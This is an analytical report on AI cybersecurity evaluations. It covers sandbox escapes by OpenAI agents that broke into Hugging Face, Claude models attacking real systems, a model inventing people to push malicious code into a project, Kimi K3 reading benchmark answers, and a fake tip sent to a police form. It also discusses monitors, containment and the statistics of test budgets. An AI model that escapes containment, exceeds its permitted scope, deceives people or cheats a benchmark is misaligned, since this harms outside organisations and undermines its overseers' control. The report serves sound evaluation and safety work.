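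Evaluators also need to run the same test under the same conditions. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while others ran it without, and learned of the difference only by reading transcripts that other evaluators had published. It therefore asks benchmark designers to specify what agents may use, and asks evaluators to share transcripts or at least describe their settings and how they checked for cheating.

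CAISI now runs its coding tests offline. Its hacking tests let agents install software packages and visit approved sites, because blocking legitimate tools could make a capable model look weaker than it is. Even this limited access needs strong containment, since OpenAI's agents got out through a package server.

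## What finding a way out shows about capability

An agent that gets out of its sandbox has done something difficult, even if evaluators have to throw away its score. Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July already had the correct flag without having exploited the assigned flaw, so a pass would not have shown that they could exploit it. OpenAI found that the agents' further work did not improve their scores. But along the way they had entered a company's live systems without its consent.

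### A score, a proof of possibility and a rate

Three claims about such an agent are easily confused but need different evidence: that it can do the set task, that it can get through real defences, and that it would do so in some share of runs.

A score is evidence of skill at the assigned task only if the agent needed that skill to earn it. One reliably recorded success is enough to show that an agent can get through real defences under the conditions of that run, and later failures don't change that. Estimating how often agents succeed requires a count of all comparable runs, including those in which nothing happened. After one success in one run, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 2.5% to 100%. Even that interval is unjustified if the evaluator looked at the run only because something had gone wrong.

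The break-out rate also mixes ability with inclination, because it is the chance that the agent tries multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds. An agent that tries in 1% of runs and succeeds in half of those attempts gets out in 0.5% of runs. An agent that tries in half of its runs and succeeds in 1% of those attempts has the same rate, even though it is much less skilled and much less restrained.

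### From simulated networks to real ones

AISI's tests had shown that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol could sustain long attacks on simulated networks. On the day OpenAI disclosed the attack, it argued that the incident "implies these theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings". It added that the models had found new ways into real systems without seeing their source code. The company's technical report in August went further, describing the agents as able to attack "hardened production environments".

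Breaking into a simulated network may not show that an agent could break into a real one, because designers usually make sure that a route through exists and often nobody is defending the network. Nobody had planted a route into Hugging Face, and the agents got in partly through previously unreported flaws. The incident shows that such an attack is possible against that target under those conditions. How far the result generalizes depends on the conditions.

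OpenAI cited test results for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its internal research model was responsible for the main break-in. According to OpenAI, a GPT-5.6 Sol agent did repeat one of the central steps on a different Hugging Face server after other agents had worked out the method. The server's access controls blocked its attempts to go much further. This is good evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol can use an attack developed by other agents, but weaker evidence that it could have developed the attack itself.

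The missing safeguards also limit the conclusion. METR thinks OpenAI's cyber classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, so a customer using the protected product could not simply have repeated the attack. But turning safeguards off doesn't add any skill, so it doesn't weaken the evidence about what the underlying model can do. That evidence matters for assessing what people could do if they obtained a comparable model without safeguards.

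Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others. Few organisations would give an intruder as much time as OpenAI did after the alert in June, and the research model had already encountered the package server in training. The escape from OpenAI's own network is therefore weaker evidence of the model's ability to get past defences. OpenAI's inaction has less bearing on the break-in at Hugging Face, whose staff had received no such warning.

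Calling Hugging Face "hardened" also needs qualification, because the agents began with 14 working user credentials that they found in a public dataset. They still had to find flaws in the servers, but the incident doesn't show that they could break into a company that had left nothing useful in public. GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect record on AISI's hardest cyber range is better evidence of reliability, but not of how the model would perform against live defenders.

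### What pooling does to the evidence

The most important condition was that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents shared what they found. The usual formula for repeated attempts assumes that runs are independent. Sharing breaks that assumption, and the effect can be very large.

Suppose an attack requires m separate discoveries, and a lone agent has probability q of making each one. The agent makes all of them with probability q^m. If k agents work separately, the chance that at least one completes the attack is

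1 − (1 − q^m)^k.

If they share every discovery at once and have time to build on it, each discovery needs only one agent to make it. The chance that the group completes the attack is then

(1 − (1 − q)^k)^m.

If success requires three discoveries and each agent has an independent 1% chance of making each one, the chance that at least one of a hundred agents succeeds is about 0.01% if they work separately and about 25% if they share discoveries. With a thousand agents, the figures are 0.1% and more than 99.9%. An evaluator who saw one success among a thousand sharing agents and concluded that a lone agent succeeds once in a thousand runs would overestimate the true rate, one in a million, by a factor of a thousand. Real agents share less perfectly, but the example shows why a group's success is a poor estimate of what its members can do alone.

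Pooling distorts estimates of inclination as well. METR found that the share of agents on the board that took part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% once one agent had confirmed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. These agents were responding to the same news and to one another. Statisticians adjust for this with an effective sample size, which for n agents with an average correlation ρ between their decisions is

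n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

If the correlation between agents' outcomes (ρ) were only 0.1, 1,200 agents would tell us about as much about a rate as 10 independent ones. Dividing the roughly 700 attackers by the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched would not give a usable rate either, because most of those agents never found the board.

#### Whose tokens count

A capability curve plots each success against the number of tokens the agent had used, which makes sense only if the agent did the work itself. The agent that first ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server relied on credentials and methods that others had found. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left in the package server and used it to regain administrator access. The token counts for those later runs exclude the work that produced the material.

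Suppose an agent breaks in after 5 million tokens, using results from 200 other agents that used 5 million each. Plotting the success at 5 million tokens understates the effort behind it by up to about 200 times, but plotting it at the group's total of about a billion probably overstates the effort, because some of the other agents will have duplicated work or pursued something unrelated. It is more sensible to treat the group as a single test subject and report its total tokens, the number of agents, the elapsed time and what the agents could share.

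A single agent given the whole group's budget might still achieve less than the group. METR believes the agents reached some milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, often through the experiments in which agents risked their own runs. But METR says it would need more experiments to establish how hard these milestones were, and that some of the coordination may have been a distraction. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer, and they sometimes overwrote or blocked one another's work.

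Because the agents in the July attack pooled their findings, the attack is weaker evidence of what a single agent can do. It is no weaker as evidence of danger, since an attacker can also run many agents that share their findings, and OpenAI expects attackers to do this.

### When someone had left the door open

In Anthropic's incidents, unlike OpenAI's, each run had a single agent and nothing blocked its access to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a search of 141,006 test runs that the company began after OpenAI's disclosure. In six of those runs, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. All six were runs of Irregular's tests, where a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the internet connection open.

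A fourth incident, from January 2026, came to light in August. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, Anthropic says that a wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. In each of the seven runs across the four incidents, one agent actively worked for 10 to 34 hours.

These runs show that one agent, working alone, can get into weakly protected real systems. July's pooled attack was less clear evidence of this. The runs are no evidence that the models could break out of a closed sandbox. In the three incidents disclosed in July, the models used basic techniques and found no complex flaws. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions.

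The incidents are more informative about the models' judgement. In July, Anthropic considered them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently believed that everything they reached was part of a simulation. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they had written. It now attributes their behaviour to recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

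Most of the evidence comes from replaying parts of the runs with small changes. Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. During the run, the model clearly identified only about 1% of the results it received as signs of the real internet. Separate copies of the model, shown the same results one at a time, judged 79% of them to come from real systems. Adding signs of a real system just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan raised the share of replays in which it mentioned that the system might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was on the public internet stopped it from using that route.

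Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that a company sharing its fictional target's name was real, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. In replays, it acted against the company's systems about 69% of the time. Evidence that the company was real had almost no effect on that rate, but a notice forbidding access cut it to about 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read data. The two models had equally open connections, so a description of the configuration alone would not show that they made different mistakes.

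#### One good outcome is not a rate either

The incident involving an internal Anthropic research model ended better because the model recognised that it was attacking a real company and stopped. In July, Anthropic took this as grounds for cautious optimism. When it later replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. The model might have stopped later in some of the others, but the original outcome looks lucky. Like a single break-in, a single act of restraint shows only that the behaviour is possible.

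Anthropic's figures show how much a rate depends on which runs evaluators count. Six runs in 141,006 is about 0.004%. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, with no solution inside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The 0.004% figure includes many runs in which the model presumably never came across an outside target, while the 80% and 30% figures come from a situation designed to provoke the behaviour. None of these figures is an estimate of how often Claude would do this in ordinary use. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

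### When evaluators had allowed access

In its late-July test, AISI gave the agents internet access on purpose, so they did not get it by finding an opening or through a mistake. AISI's *Incident Report* therefore says that no agent escaped its sandbox, and it found no attempt to do so. The 19 out-of-bounds actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who refused.

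This is mixed evidence of ability. Mythos 5 could plan and sustain an attempt to deceive real people without anyone asking it to, which AISI had not seen before. But the most serious attempts failed, and one refusal by one maintainer is compatible with almost any success rate, so these attempts do not establish whether such deception works. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow.

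As evidence about the models' judgement, AISI's counts come closer to a rate than those from the July attack, because AISI knows how many runs each model had. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%), and the other five models in none of their 44 runs combined. But the runs were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions for using accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. Some prompts also wrongly led agents to believe that they had to go beyond the task's scope. That doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task as intended. AISI concludes that the behaviour was possible and sustained, but cannot yet say how likely it is elsewhere.

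### The dispute over Kimi K3

In August, a much less dramatic case led to an argument about who was at fault. Frontier Security, an American start-up, was testing Kimi K3, a publicly downloadable model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Frontier ran the test independently, using sandbox software that AISI offers for free. The model found that it could reach GitHub, downloaded the benchmark's files and read the solutions, but it did not attack any outside system.

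In *Kimi K3 Escaped Its Sandbox and Cheated the Benchmark*, Callahan (2026) reports that Frontier acknowledged a leak in the sandbox but said the model had exploited the leak because it lacked internal guardrails. Frontier believed it had used the default configuration for this type of test, and argued that the software should block network access unless an evaluator deliberately turns it on. AISI replied that the leak resulted from the tester's configuration choices. Its software is a toolkit that evaluators have to adapt to their own risks, and some tests need internet access.

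Both can be right, since a safer default would prevent some mistakes and an evaluator running a hacking test should still check what the agent can reach. Neither point has much to do with Kimi K3's ability. Downloading public files is an ordinary task for a coding agent, and The Next Web (2026) notes that a high score obtained this way would measure the sandbox's flaws and not the model's skill.

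Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, told Bloomberg that the lack of guardrails made Kimi K3 "a very good hacking model". This confuses the model's willingness to hack with its skill at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested the model separately and found it significantly weaker at hacking than the latest leading models. A willing but weaker model can still be useful to an attacker, but how useful depends on the skill these tests measure, not on whether it looked up some answers.

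The case is also only weak evidence that Kimi K3 has unusually poor judgement. Frontier itself warned that other models with similar access could probably do the same, according to The Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment*. To blame this model's guardrails, Frontier would need to put other models in the same leaky sandbox, with the same instructions, and find that they left the answers alone.

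### Bad configuration or new capability

Some security specialists see these incidents mainly as a failure to set up tests properly. In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar argues that the July attack was mainly about containment and that long-established security practices still decide the outcome. Much of the evidence supports him. Anthropic's models went through an open connection, AISI had allowed access, and Kimi K3 found a gap in its sandbox. Even OpenAI's agents benefited from a shared server and from credentials that people had left in public. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended.

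That is a strong argument about prevention, but the models may still have had new abilities. OpenAI had tested its sandbox and had not given the agents a route to the internet. The agents got out by finding previously unknown flaws in professional software, and a weaker agent would have stayed inside the same sandbox. Even if the shared server was a design mistake, it became a way out only once agents were skilled enough to exploit it.

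AISI's case supports a similar point about behaviour. Such tests commonly allowed open internet access, which as far as AISI knew had not previously led to anything this serious. AISI says it did not reconsider the risk quickly enough as models advanced. It is now checking old tests for cases it missed, so the difference from earlier models may turn out to be smaller than it appears. OpenAI likewise concluded that July's attack was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

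A different sceptical argument is that the July agents were capable but not special. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* argues that many models could have done the same, because smaller models can equal the leading ones when the surrounding software is good enough. It cites Aisle, a Czech company that used a smaller, cheaper model to reproduce some of Mythos's discoveries of software flaws. This example does not establish that many models could have carried out the July attack, because reproducing a known discovery is easier than making it, and finding flaws is only part of a break-in that lasts several days. If the argument is right, though, more models can carry out such attacks than OpenAI's account suggests.

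## How much elicitation a safety decision needs

If good supporting software can bring a weaker model close to the leading ones, a failed test is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability unless the evaluators used software as good as an attacker would have. They would also have to match the tokens, repeated attempts and other elicitation effort that someone with a reason to misuse the model could put in.

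A success needs no such condition, so evaluators need to try hardest when the results look reassuring.

Constantin (2026), in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*, reports that the American consulting firm tested 18 models on breaking into a live network and only Claude Mythos finished. Cheap supporting software then closed the gap between Mythos and the other models. Someone who saw only the first result might have concluded that the other 17 lacked the skill.

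### What the frameworks require

Three leading developers have written policies on how much elicitation to do. The safety and security chapter of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, also covers this. The code is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The table compares the code with the 2025 versions of the three company policies.

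| Document | Compute | Tools and training | Whose effort the test should match |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | the model's most capable settings | the best supporting software available, a version that almost never refuses, and fine-tuning if OpenAI will release the weights | the high end of what the expected attackers could manage |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | enough to extrapolate to realistic attackers | a version without safety training that could hide abilities, with allowance for better software, fine-tuning and expert prompts | realistic attackers, including any who steal the model |
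| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | not specified | suitable supporting software and other additions | systems that people are likely to build with the model |
| EU Code of Practice | adjusted inference compute, with budgets that allow long runs, parallel runs and repeats | state-of-the-art software, tools, prompts and fine-tuning | realistic misusers, and the model's expected use |

The EU code is the most explicit about compute, but none of the four gives a number of tokens or attempts. A fixed number would soon be out of date, since budgets that were generous for the models of early 2025 stop those of 2026 before they finish. Without a fixed number, the budget depends heavily on which attackers the developer has in mind. A company that worries mainly about lone criminals can justify a much smaller budget than one that worries about intelligence services, and outsiders can't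 check either choice unless the company publishes its budget.

OpenAI's framework treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do, because supporting software keeps improving after the test. This is a good reason to repeat tests on models already in use. Anthropic now has a regular occasion to do so, since it publishes risk reports every three to six months under its scaling policy, according to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

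### What a high-budget test costs

A single long run is cheap by the standards of AI research. When AISI and Irregular tested recent models on hacking tasks, AISI's runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's runs of up to 1,000 turns averaged less than $1 on easier challenges and up to $20 on medium and most hard ones. Runs on a few hard challenges cost close to $100 each.

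The expense comes from the number of runs. At $10 per attempt, ten attempts at each of AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks would cost about $7,100. Showing that the success rate on a task is below 2% takes 149 straight failures, which would cost about $106,000 across all 71 tasks.

Larger budgets also bring diminishing returns, because the success rates AISI measured grew only with the logarithm of the number of tokens. If each doubling adds 3 points, a gain of 12 points requires 16 times the tokens. Some abilities may still appear only at very large budgets. AISI cites MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. Using up to a billion tokens, one recent model made progress there that earlier models could not, on work that would have taken a human engineer weeks.

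#### Cost per success

Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It should start high, because small budgets produce few successes, then fall, and finally rise again as extra tokens go to runs that can no longer succeed because of an earlier mistake. AISI and Irregular found this pattern on subsets of their difficult challenges. They suggest that the budget with the lowest cost per success gives a good estimate of capability without overspending.

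The measure is useful for estimating what an attack would cost, but it can be a poor guide to how large a budget a safety test needs. AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. At the smaller budget, a run uses at most 2 million tokens, so each success takes at most 2 ÷ 0.05 = 40 million. At the larger budget, the 70% of runs that fail use all 50 million tokens, so each success takes at least

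(0.7 × 50 million) ÷ 0.3 ≈ 117 million tokens.

An evaluator who chose between these budgets by cost per success would pick the smaller one and report a 5% success rate, even though the model had reached 30% with the larger one. This matters if a safety threshold lies between those two rates.

### The Zero Energy test

AISI got a clear result for a modest sum from its hardest cyber range, Zero Energy. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the range as a company network designed with likely threats in mind, whose security design had passed a review. Nobody had deliberately planted a way in. According to Constantin, AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

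GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, took a median of 42.6 hours and cost a median of $429. It succeeded in 11 runs, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) attributes the loss of the twelfth to an unrelated infrastructure problem. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

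Twelve runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price cost about $2,000. Building the range will have cost far more. The new models solved it the first time AISI tested them, so it can't be used to measure how much better the next models are. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, said the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

Evaluators may also run out of time before they run out of money. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra over four days, from 10 to 13 November, shortly before its release. Evaluators can run many agents in parallel, but that doesn't shorten any one run. If a harder range took ten times as long, the median run would last more than six days, which is too long for a four-day test.

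#### Conditions that favoured the models

The result in Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) does not describe the public versions of the model, because the safeguards were disabled. The paper notes two other limits: no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

The lack of defenders is a serious limitation. An agent that experiments for 15 hours is likely to do things an alert security team would notice, but Zero Energy can't show whether the team would notice them in time. The setup error also makes the successes less impressive, because the extra access replaced some work a real intruder would have had to do.

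These same conditions make a failure more informative. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, even with nobody defending the network. If it had the same head start, its failure is fairly strong evidence that it could not have broken into a comparable defended network with the same budget, and that the head start was not enough by itself.

#### What it means for the "Critical" rating

OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra a "Critical" rating for hacking ability when it launched the model, and AISI says its results support that rating for both models. According to OpenAI, a model reaches this threshold if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems and develop working attacks on them, all without human help. A model also reaches it if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

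Zero Energy is good evidence for the second route because the network followed many defensive best practices and had no intended solution, and the models worked without help. It is much weaker evidence for the first route, which concerns "many" critical systems in the real world, because it is a single simulated company network.

Irregular reached a more cautious conclusion about GPT-6 Astra. It found that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws across a range of targets, but did not successfully attack any that were fully hardened. This is compatible with AISI's finding if Irregular's targets were harder than AISI's network. The two findings show how much the rating depends on what counts as "hardened", which the threshold leaves to judgement.

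OpenAI did not need to settle this before acting. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, it said the model's preliminary results were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level. That is a sensible standard for precautions, since unnecessary safeguards are better than missing ones. But it is demanding for evaluators, because ruling out a capability takes far more elicitation than demonstrating one.

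### Whether attackers could pay for such budgets

One objection to testing with very large compute budgets is that it measures a danger few people could cause. If a model succeeds only after thousands of dollars of computation, most criminals will choose a cheaper option, and a developer that restricts the model because of that result may be withholding a useful product for little benefit.

The objection is weak for Zero Energy. At the median cost of $168 a run, $10,000 would buy about 60 runs, and someone hoping to extort money from a company could easily justify spending that much. An attacker would also need a model with its safeguards disabled, which may be harder to get than the money.

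The objection is more persuasive for an attack like the one in July, in which hundreds of agents worked together for days. OpenAI has not published the cost, but it was presumably far more than most criminals would spend. But governments could afford it, and some have their own hackers who could direct the agents. A test at that scale therefore helps show what a state could do with the model, even if it exaggerates the threat from ordinary crime.

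Prices also change quickly. The Decoder reports AISI's estimates for a 100-million-token cyber range test: about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The last two are open models, which anyone can download. The most expensive test cost about 70 times as much as the cheapest, but the models may not have got equally far. AISI also made a fairer comparison, using individual tasks that both models in a pair solved reliably, and found costs from about $15 per task with Opus 4.6 to 28 cents with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

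These are mostly differences between models, so they show that a given level of ability gets cheaper, but not necessarily that any one model does. Before a developer decides whether to release a model, evaluators need to estimate how much cheaper that model will become while people use it. If they expect its price per token to fall to a tenth, they should test it with about ten times the tokens that today's attacker could afford. The case for a wide margin is strongest when the developer plans to publish the weights, because it can't withdraw them later.

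A capability curve can settle much of this disagreement. If evaluators plot the success rate against money as well as tokens, readers can look up the rate for a criminal with $200, a gang with $20,000 or a state with far more. Someone who thinks only small budgets matter can ignore the results for larger ones, but evaluators have to run the expensive tests first to give readers that choice.

How much attackers can spend is irrelevant to the risk that a model will do harm on its own initiative. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, nobody had asked them to, and OpenAI was paying for the compute. When a developer decides whether to use a model for long unsupervised work inside the company, the relevant budget is the one it plans to give the model.

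### Full elicitation and containment

The frameworks call for capable settings, good tools and few refusals. OpenAI's July test had all of these, and far larger inference budgets than its products. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes running models without their cyber safeguards as standard for hacking tests. Evaluators who follow good elicitation practice will therefore keep creating similar conditions, with more capable models each time.

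Part of the conflict is avoidable. Unlike refusals and classifiers, monitoring for actions outside the test doesn't have to interfere with the skill being tested, and neither does a clear instruction about which systems are off limits. OpenAI could probably have kept both in July without losing much information about the models' hacking ability.

Developers have since changed how they supervise models. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August, describes a real-time classifier that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also added transcript monitoring and developed security practices for outside evaluators.

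OpenAI shut down its ExploitGym runs in July. For GPT-6 Astra, it describes monitoring entire runs, including the model's written reasoning, and requiring the model to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it internally.

#### Monitors that end a run

Ending a run at the first sign of an escape attempt is safer than waiting for a person to read an alert, as OpenAI's staff did in June. But it can bias the score, because legitimate hacking inside a test looks much like an attempt to get out of it, and a monitor will sometimes stop an agent that was working on its assigned task.

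Suppose the monitor has a 1% chance of a false alarm in each million tokens, and a false alarm stops the run. The chance that a run of n million tokens that breaks no rules will finish is 0.99^n, which is about 90% for 10 million tokens, 61% for 50 million and 37% for 100 million. The monitor acts like a token cap that takes effect at random, and it mostly affects the longest tasks. To lose no more than 5% of 100-million-token runs to false alarms, evaluators would need a false alarm rate of about 0.05% per million tokens.

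Evaluators can reduce the damage from false alarms by pausing a run instead of ending it, so that a person can check the alarm and resume the run if the agent did not break the rules. This requires staff on call throughout the test, because otherwise a run paused on a Friday evening may not resume until Monday.

#### Cutting off the internet

In October, Anthropic went further and turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), the company will not restore it until its monitoring measures "reliably catch behaviors like these". Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that these behaviours occurred in internal use as well as in tests.

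Anthropic considers these cases significantly less severe than the break-ins it had disclosed earlier and says they had minimal real-world impact. The cases included running commands on a server through a basic software flaw and getting around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token. Some involved US government websites, and Anthropic briefed the White House.

The best-known case had little to do with large compute budgets or hacking skill. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to come up with example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. According to Bot Mutiny, it landed on a page about an unsolved murder and sent a made-up tip through a Philadelphia police form. Its instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. The police system marked the tip, dated 18 July, as spam. The department called the two-month delay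 in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

A small model on a simple task can therefore cause trouble if it has access to real websites. This supports restricting all internal tests, not just hacking tests with long runs, because perfectly containing the hacking tests would not have stopped the false tip.

Running a test offline can also make the score too low, because the agent may have fewer tools than a realistic attacker, which is the standard the frameworks themselves set. But it removes one reason for the score to be too high, since the agent can't look up published answers. The net effect will differ from test to test, so evaluators should not compare scores from before and after the restriction as if only the model had changed.

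Stored copies of software and documentation can replace some of what is missing, but they have to be disconnected from the public sources. The package server that OpenAI's agents used in July kept stored copies too, but it could still reach those sources. Disconnected copies go out of date, so an agent may fail because it lacks a tool that any attacker could download in a minute.

Evaluators could estimate how much an offline test misses by giving the same model a sample of tasks both offline and online. Most runs would be offline, and humans would closely supervise the few online ones, so evaluators would not have to give thousands of unsupervised agents internet access. If the model does no better online, the offline score is probably adequate. If it does much better, the difference gives a rough estimate of the loss.

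### What an evaluation report should state

AISI asks evaluators to publish their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, so that readers can tell a weak model from a test that stopped it too early. To judge whether a failure means much, readers need at least the following:

- the budget for each run in tokens, money and hours, and whether agents could share their work
- the number of runs per task, the number of answers allowed in each run, and whether the agent learned if an answer was right
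- the safeguards that were active, the tools and internet access provided, and any extra training
- how the evaluators know that each task can be solved
- the number of runs in which the agent broke the rules or a monitor stopped it, and how these affected the score
- whether the model was still solving new tasks when the budget ran out

Impossible tasks affect the score as well as the agents' behaviour. If 35% of the tasks in a test are impossible, which is within the range ExploitGym estimates, a perfect model would score 65%. A model that scored 52% would look mediocre even though it had solved 80% of the solvable tasks. If a developer set its safety threshold at 70%, no model could reach it on this test, however dangerous the model was.

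With this information, a report could replace "the model failed the test" with: "With safeguards off and standard tools available offline, the model failed all ten runs of 100 million tokens, at about $85 each. A human expert has solved the task. The monitor stopped no runs, and the agent was still completing new steps when the tokens ran out." A reader can work out from this that the true success rate at that budget could be as high as 26%, and might be higher with more tokens. A reader of the short version could not tell that the result is a poor basis for concluding that the model is safe.

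#### Minimum informative budgets

Evaluators cannot keep doubling the compute budget forever, so they need a rule for when to stop. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it wants to define by checking whether the set of tasks a model can solve has stopped growing with more compute. It already tests leading models at several budgets, with very large ones for the hardest tasks.

A simple version of the rule would be to stop after two doublings in a row with no newly solved tasks. How well this works depends on the number of tasks. Suppose the model is still improving, and each task independently has a 3% chance of being newly solved at each doubling. With 71 tasks, the chance of seeing no new solutions in two doublings is 0.97^142, or about 1%, so evaluators would rarely stop too soon. With 12 tasks, it is 0.97^24, or about 48%, so they would stop too soon almost half the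 time, after paying for two very expensive rounds of runs.

A cyber range is a single task, so evaluators would have to count the steps an agent completes instead. That is less reliable, because steps depend on one another and an agent stuck on the fifth can't show that it could do the sixth. Starting some runs partway through the attack may be more informative. AISI could then find out whether a single obstacle is stopping the model or whether it lacks most of the necessary skills, using a fraction of the compute needed to make every run long enough to reach the later steps.
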